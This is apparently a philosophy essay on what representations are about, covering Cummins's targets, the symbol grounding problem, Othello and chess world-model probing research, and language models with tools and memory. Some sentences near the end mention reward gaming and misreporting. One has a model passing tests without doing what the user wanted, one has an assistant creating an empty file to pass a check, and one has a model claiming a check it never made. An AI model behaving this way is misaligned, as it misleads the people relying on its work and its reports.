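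John Haugeland raised a different challenge, about targets themselves. Mann and Pain describe his example of insect-eating birds that live among butterflies, some of them poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and the birds have developed a mechanism that makes them avoid yellow butterflies. The red and green stripes of a harmless kind happen to trigger the same mechanism, so the birds avoid those butterflies too. Haugeland held that we cannot say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because only the mechanism's normal operation could make yellow its target, and it normally responds to the stripes as well. This seems right about yellow. But if selection favoured the mechanism because it kept birds from eating poison, one could say that its target is poisonous butterflies, and that every bird in the species is wrong about the striped ones.

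### If Cummins is wrong about content

Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, gives other reasons to doubt that all content is a match of structure. Simms argues that representations which don't resemble their objects are better at representing abstract properties, combining with one another and keeping track of individuals. The label "Ann" can keep referring to a person however her appearance changes, because it doesn't depend on what she looks like. Simms suspects that a mind may contain both kinds of content, some in a representation's form and some arising from use.

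Most of what Cummins says about targets would survive this. His claim that an intender's function and the state of the world determine a target doesn't involve isomorphism. His example of the student who chose a true but wrong answer about letter recognition doesn't depend on the stored sentence sharing any structure with the fact it describes. A target would still depend on the parts of the system that produce and use a representation. The theory of error requires only an account of content on which a representation can fail to match its target on a particular occasion.

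Some of his verdicts would need an extra condition. In the rewired chess machine, for example, R1 would keep its content only if LOOK-AHEAD read the matrix as the old routines did. Forced errors remain possible as long as the rule covers cases in which no representation is correct. A rule for reading the visual system's Euclidean images can determine what each image represents even if space never exactly matches any of them.

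Someone studying an unfamiliar chess machine has to find the reading rule without assuming that every matrix is right. The opening position is a good place to start. White and Black are at opposite ends, and each king and queen stand on different sides of the centre line, so only one of the eight ways of laying the matrix over the board will fit. The investigator can then test that reading on many other positions. If it fits hundreds of matrices and fails for one, the machine has most likely made a mistake. This method uses the machine's successes as evidence of what its matrices represent. Cummins can allow that, because it does not make content consist in success.

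## What an artificial system can be about

Anyone who can read a chess program's code can see which routine fills CURRENT_POSITION and which routines look it up, and so learn what the matrix is for. A trained neural network has no such code. It consists of connection strengths that training has adjusted, and nobody wrote any part of it to represent a particular thing. A language model is a network of this kind trained on text, and people now often run one inside a larger program that gives it tools and stored notes. The procedure for finding a target applies to all these systems, but the evidence comes from different places.

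### Programs that somebody wrote

It is usually easier to say what a variable in a hand-written program is for than to say who its target belongs to. A note on a fridge is supposed to remind someone to buy milk, but that purpose belongs to the person who wrote it, not to the paper. Perhaps a chess program's matrix is supposed to represent the current position only in this sense, which Haugeland called derivative.

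The matrix's function comes from the programmer, but that doesn't mean it lasts only as long as somebody interprets the program. If the programmer dies and the program runs unattended, leaving the bishop out of the matrix still makes the program lose games, for the same reason as before. If natural selection gave our visual systems their functions, those functions also came from outside us, but few people would conclude that our targets belong to natural selection.

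A program's target can even differ from what every programmer intended. Suppose a programmer writes a routine to store the current position in a matrix, but by mistake it stores the position before the opponent's latest move. The program plays badly. A second programmer never finds the cause, but discovers by experiment that the program improves if every routine that reads the matrix first plays the opponent's latest move on it. The program now plays well, and people copy it for years. Nobody intended the matrix to represent the previous position, but every routine that reads it depends on its doing so. If somebody now corrected the original mistake, those routines would apply the opponent's latest move to a position that already included it.

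If the original programmer's intention determines the target, the matrix has been wrong throughout every good game the program has played. On the selected-effect account, the target is the previous position, because the matrix helped the program spread by supplying that position. This answer seems better, and it means that the target is not an idea in a programmer's mind.

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument against crediting programs with meaning of their own. Searle imagined himself in a room, following a program's instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) holds that he could run any program this way and answer well enough to pass the Turing Test in Chinese, but still not understand a word of the language.

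Searle's argument is about understanding, and having a target requires less. Suppose the instructions tell Searle to keep a slip of paper in a tray and to change the marks on it when a question contains certain symbols. The slip records which city the questioner lives in, and later instructions use it to recommend restaurants. If Searle copies a mark wrongly, someone in Shanghai gets the name of a restaurant in Beijing. Searle doesn't know that the slip is about cities, but the explanation of the mistake is still that the slip was supposed to show the questioner's city and showed another one. A supporter of Searle could reply that "supposed to" only describes what whoever wrote the instructions wanted. The chess program with the delayed matrix is a reason to doubt that this is always true, although people's choices about which programs to copy still helped give the matrix its function.

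### The symbol grounding problem

A computer processes symbols by their form. If a programmer swapped the letters B and Q everywhere in a chess program, the program would play exactly as before, because nothing in the processing depends on what B stands for. It is therefore unclear how the symbols could mean anything except to the people who interpret them, a difficulty known as the symbol grounding problem. The problem is often compared to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols the learner can't read.

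In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer traces the difficulty to the many possible interpretations of any system of symbols and rules. For example, the usual rules of arithmetic for whole numbers, written in first-order logic (a standard formal language in mathematics), also hold for collections that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Since even such exact rules do not single out the ordinary numbers, Schweizer doubts that a program for processing Chinese could give each Chinese symbol a unique meaning.

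In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) presents a dilemma for the view that the mind is a digital computer. The symbols such a mind computes over either have meaning or lack it. If they have meaning, the theory presupposes what it was meant to explain. If they lack it, the mind seems to have no thoughts with which to give them meaning.

Most proposed solutions connect the symbols with the world through causes, learning or evolution. Schweizer thinks this only moves the problem to the senses. The same signals could come from a real room or from a good enough simulation of one. If someone secretly swaps two identical mugs, the viewer receives the same signals from a different object. Physical influences also run from the object to the mind, and none runs back to pick out the object. He concludes that neither programs nor people have aboutness in Brentano's sense. They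 have internal states that correlate with things, as the bend of a thermostat's metal strip correlates with temperature, and we call these states representations when it suits us.

The theory of targets can explain the mug case without supposing that anything travels outwards from the viewer's head. If a mechanism's function is to represent the mug in front of the viewer, its target is the first mug before the swap and the second mug afterwards. The viewer's state doesn't have to distinguish the two, because the target depends on which mug is actually there. If another mechanism's function is to keep track of the mug that the viewer drank from this morning, it will be in error after the swap.

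Schweizer would reply that functions give us only the convenient kind of representation. But on his account, what such a representation is about is a matter of convention, so nobody can be mistaken about it. People can be mistaken about functions, as Aristotle was when he thought the brain was for cooling the blood. If functions depend on history, they are more than convenient descriptions, even if they fall short of the "intentional arrow" that Schweizer thinks genuine aboutness would need.

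Chapter 9 of Cummins's 1996 book is titled "Why There Is No Symbol Grounding Problem", and his theory of content suggests an argument for that claim. Whether or not the machine has a camera, the matrix R3 represents the position P3 as soon as the matrix exists, because the two share a structure. Connecting the machine to a board helps to determine the matrix's target, which is the position it is supposed to represent, but the matrix does not need that connection to have content. In response to Müller's dilemma, Cummins could say that the symbols have meaning from the start, without assuming that anyone already understands them. The word "bishop" shares no structure with a bishop, but Cummins does not count words as representations.

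This argument depends on the claim that structure determines content. R1 matches many things, which is the same surplus of interpretations that Schweizer finds in arithmetic. If only a reading rule can remove the surplus, something has to give the machine that rule, so part of the grounding problem remains.

### Networks trained on game records

Nobody names the variables in a trained network, so researchers have to look for them. The board game Othello became a standard test case because it is simple but has too many possible games for a network to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but working out the discs' colours requires following the game.

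Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small networks to continue lists of Othello moves. The networks had eight layers and the same general design as the GPT language models. They received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game, and never received the rules or a picture of the board. The team trained one network on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

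The team looked for the board inside these networks using *probes*, small separate programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Here, the fact was whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe can only add up the activity with different weights, while a nonlinear probe can combine it in more complicated ways. The table shows each probe's result from the layer where it did best.

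| Network | Top choice of move illegal | Linear probe wrong about a square | Nonlinear probe wrong about a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising games does not explain these results. The team trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top choice was illegal in only 0.02 per cent of tests. But accurate probes show only a correlation. The moves determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a bare record of the moves, even if the network never used that information. The poor results with the untrained network suggest that these probes did not work out the board entirely by themselves, but they do not show that the trained networks used the information the probes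 found.

The team therefore altered the board inside the network. They chose one square, changed its state in the board that the probe reported, and called the altered board B′. They then adjusted the network's activity x in small steps until the probe reported B′:

new x = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α is the step size. The network then predicted the next move. B′ was reachable by legal play in 1,000 tests and unreachable in another 1,000. The team compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves in B′, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The average was 0.12 errors for the reachable positions and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Compared with the same altered boards, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors.

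This is the substitution test from the procedure for identifying an intender. The later layers used a false board, even one that no legal game could have produced, in the same way as a true one, so they were using the pattern as a record of where the discs were.

The network also tended to undo the changes. When the team altered a disc at one layer, the next layer could change it back, so they had to repeat the alteration at each later layer. The later layers receive information from earlier in the list of moves, which the alteration had not affected, so they may have recomputed the board without detecting any mistake. Even so, the pattern moved back towards the position that followed from the moves, as one would expect if that position was its target.

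The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the network instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is, so a linear probe for "black" has to detect opposite categories on alternate turns. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked, and simple vector arithmetic on the internal board was enough to control the network's moves. Someone who had insisted on reading the pattern as black and white might have mistaken errors in their own reading for errors by the network.

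Adam Karvonen (2024) extended these early results to chess by training a network on records of real games, with the sole task of predicting the next character. He found a representation of the board that he could edit, and evidence that the network also estimated the players' skill. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models of different designs on Othello. They matched the models' features with the board using a method that needs no labelled examples, and report accuracy of up to 99 per cent. The models had also learned very similar features, which fits the view that systems can share a target without sharing a whole architecture.

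*MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules of the game, so that the same moves lead to different boards. For a network trained on several versions, the target therefore depends on the rules as well as the moves. A network that applied the wrong version's rules could produce a board that was correct under those rules but wrong for the game being played.

*MetaOthello* also reports that researchers have largely agreed on a working definition of a "world model" as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. The definition is useful for finding such representations, but it leaves out what they are for. Taken literally, it might even include a stored list of moves, since someone who knew the rules could reconstruct the board from the list.

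The case for a target is stronger than the definition requires. One part of the Othello network produces a pattern from the moves, and later parts use it to predict which moves could come next. Training strengthened the connections that improved these predictions, and they did so because the pattern matched the position. If learning can give a mechanism a function, the function here is to represent the current position. The networks trained on random games and on championship games both needed an accurate record of the board, but they used it differently. In the random-game network, a predicted move depended mostly on the squares that made it legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, presumably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

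The rules of Othello determine which position follows from the moves, so the network had something to be about even though the 20 million random games involved no board or discs. A stronger objection than the missing board is that the structure of the game cannot show which corner of the pattern is A1. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, and these symmetries turn any of the four possible opening moves into any other. To identify A1, one has to look at how the network uses its input symbols, and those symbols stand for particular squares only because of the notation people use to record games.

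More evidence about the network's mistakes would help confirm the target. The championship network's top choice was illegal about once in 20 moves. A researcher could look for cases where the internal board also had a wrong disc, correct that disc, and see whether the network then chose a legal move. If it did, the misrepresentation would explain the illegal move. If not, the fault would probably lie in how the later layers used the board.

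### The next word and the world

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. During the main phase of training, its penalty at each point is

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the connections to reduce the average loss, which does not depend on whether the text is true.

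The main reason for thinking that the next token is a language model's only target is that training rewards the model for predicting text even when the text is false. Suppose the training text includes many transcripts of a quiz in which the host asks for the capital of Australia, and 70 per cent of the contestants say "Sydney". The best prediction after that question gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, although the capital is Canberra. A model that put nearly all the probability on "Canberra" would predict the text less accurately. If training gives the model's states their functions, and it rewarded only prediction, then perhaps every state's only function is to predict text.

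The Othello networks are a counterexample to this argument. They too were trained only to predict the next move, but they developed a part that represents the board. A mechanism can have its own target while contributing to a larger task, as an edge detector does in a visual system. To predict the contestants' answers, a language model might combine a representation of the real capital with an estimate of how much contestants know. The output "Sydney" could then correctly predict their answers while an internal state correctly represented Canberra as the capital.

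It is harder to say whether such a state would be about the capital itself or about what texts say the capital is. Suppose that, because of a surveyor's mistake, every book gives a mountain's height as 3,000 metres when it is 2,950. A model trained on those books will presumably represent 3,000. This is an error if the target is the mountain's height, but not if the target is the figure in the books. Training favours the books as the target, because a state that matched them would have reduced the loss, while one that matched the mountain would have increased it. A person who had read only those books would be wrong about the mountain. But the person can also use the figure to plan a climb, whose success depends on the mountain.

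Game records avoid some of this difficulty, because the position limits which moves the players can make and so what the record contains. A network that tracks the position does not have to rely on anyone's opinion of it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who call the grounding problem for networks the "vector grounding problem", argue that training on prediction alone can give internal states functions that involve the world, but only in limited domains. *MetaOthello* also mentions work from 2023 on how language models represent space and time. A map of cities inside a model would help it predict what people write about journeys, which depends partly on where the cities are. But if all the atlases had misplaced a city, the model's map would probably do the same.

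Mollo and Millière's other argument concerns the tuning that follows the main phase of training. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. If the raters prefer true answers, states of the model that match the facts will help it produce those answers, and training will tend to preserve these states for that reason.

But raters can only reward what they believe to be true. Suppose they judge answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 50 of them. A model whose states matched the facts would earn approval 950 times, and one whose states matched the raters' beliefs would earn it every time. This does not show that the raters' beliefs are the target, because a model can learn the raters' mistakes only if they follow a pattern. If the mistakes do not, matching the facts is the best the model can do, and the facts explain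 its success in the 950 cases. If the mistakes come from a common misconception, however, the model can learn it, and its states on that subject may be about what people think. A model's targets could therefore vary from one subject to another.

Some training depends less on opinion because the developer rewards the model automatically when a program it has written passes a set of tests, or when a proof passes a checker. But a program can pass the tests without doing what the user wanted, and the model's states may have been useful only for passing the tests.

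A researcher could look for evidence of a target in the world by finding a state that a probe decodes as "Canberra is the capital", both when the model answers a direct question and when it predicts a badly informed contestant's answer. The researcher could then alter this state to represent Melbourne. If the model then gave "Melbourne" as its own answer and predicted that well-informed contestants would say it too, but still predicted "Sydney" for the others, the state would be working as a record of the capital rather than a prediction of the next word. This would not show whether the state's target was the capital itself or what reliable texts say about it. Testing that would require a case in which the texts were wrong and the system had some way of detecting the error.

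### Whether a model's words refer

A word can refer to something even if no internal state of the system that produced it has that thing as a target. Moisl's *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning* describes a long tradition in which words stand for concepts in the mind, and these concepts get their meaning from the thinker's interaction with the environment. On this view, a model that has encountered only text could hardly use "Lisbon" to refer to Lisbon.

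Hilary Putnam argued that what the words of a public language refer to depends partly on the speaker's environment and linguistic community, not only on the speaker's psychological states. For example, a reader who finds an obscure poet's name in a footnote can ask who the poet was, and the question will be about the right person because the name has passed from people who knew the poet, through other writers, to the reader.

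Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the same idea to language models. They argue that the history connecting the words in training texts with things in the world may be enough for the models' words to refer. This seems plausible, at least for names. An ant that happened to trace "Lisbon" in sand would not have referred to anything, but a model produces the word because people have used it for the city. The same is true of a photocopier, and we would say that its copies only preserve somebody else's reference. A model differs from a photocopier when it composes a sentence that nobody has written before, because that sentence has no earlier author.

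Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that uses the word "Sydney" doesn't necessarily have the city as a target. Schweizer points out that if the environment and the community determine reference, a speaker's internal states contribute very little to it. "Sydney" refers to the city both when a model predicts a contestant's answer and when it answers a user's question. But the target is different in each case, so the same word may be correct as a prediction and wrong as an answer.

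### Tools, memory and goals

According to *Intentionality and Computationalism*, Stevan Harnad argued that a system needs sensors and motors before it can have intentionality, because they connect its internal representations to the world. Mollo and Millière deny that a body or additional senses are necessary or sufficient for grounding. The theory of targets largely supports them, since a chess program needs only text to aim at positions. But access to the world affects which targets a system can have, especially targets that concern the present.

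Suppose a language model controls the heating in an office. From its training alone, it can represent how warm offices usually are in January. If the surrounding program gives it a thermometer reading every ten minutes, and the model uses the reading to decide whether to turn on the boiler, the reading's target is the office's present temperature, because the system does its job only if the reading matches that temperature. This is true even though the reading reaches the model as more text to continue.

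To test this, an engineer could give the system a reading of 5°C when the office is at 19°C. If the boiler comes on, the system has used the reading as the temperature. It would be better evidence if a system with two thermometers detected that they disagreed, took new readings and stopped using the faulty one. The engineer should check the equipment's log, because a language model can write a convincing sentence about checking a thermometer without having checked it.

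Stored notes let a system aim at the same individual over a longer time. Suppose an assistant saves the note "allergic to nuts" after one conversation and looks it up a month later to plan a meal. The note's target is the user's allergies, even though the original conversation is gone. But two people may share the account, and the one with no allergies may ask for a recipe. Whether the note is then an error depends on whether the system uses it for the account holder or for whoever is typing. If the program selects notes by name, its code may settle the question. If it gives all the notes to the model, we have to find out how the model uses them, for instance by changing the name at the start of the conversation and seeing whether the recipe changes.

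A record and a goal can have the same target, so adding a goal does not necessarily add a target. Suppose an assistant's notes include the sentence "The report is in the archive folder" in both a list of facts and a list of things to achieve. The target in each case is the report's location. The model receives both lists as text, so it may not treat them differently even though their headings differ. One could test whether it does by adding the sentence to the list of facts when the report is actually somewhere else. If the assistant uses that list as a record, it should leave the report where it is, because the goal appears to have been achieved.

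Goals affect targets indirectly, by giving a system tasks that fail when its records are wrong. A model that only describes an archive can do well with a plausible description, but an assistant that has to retrieve a report needs an accurate record of where the report is. If developers train the assistant on whether it retrieves the right reports, training will favour states that match the actual folders, and not just what people say about them. This depends on how the developers measure success. If they check only for a file with the right name, the assistant could pass by creating an empty one, so passing would be poor evidence that any of its states were about the report.

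In systems like these, some targets belong to the whole assembly and not to the model alone. If an engineer replaced the model that controls the heating but kept the thermometer, the boiler and the rest of the program, the thermometer's reading would still have the office's temperature as its target, because the new model would use the reading for the same purpose. But the engineer would have to investigate the new model's internal states separately, since its training might have given them different functions.
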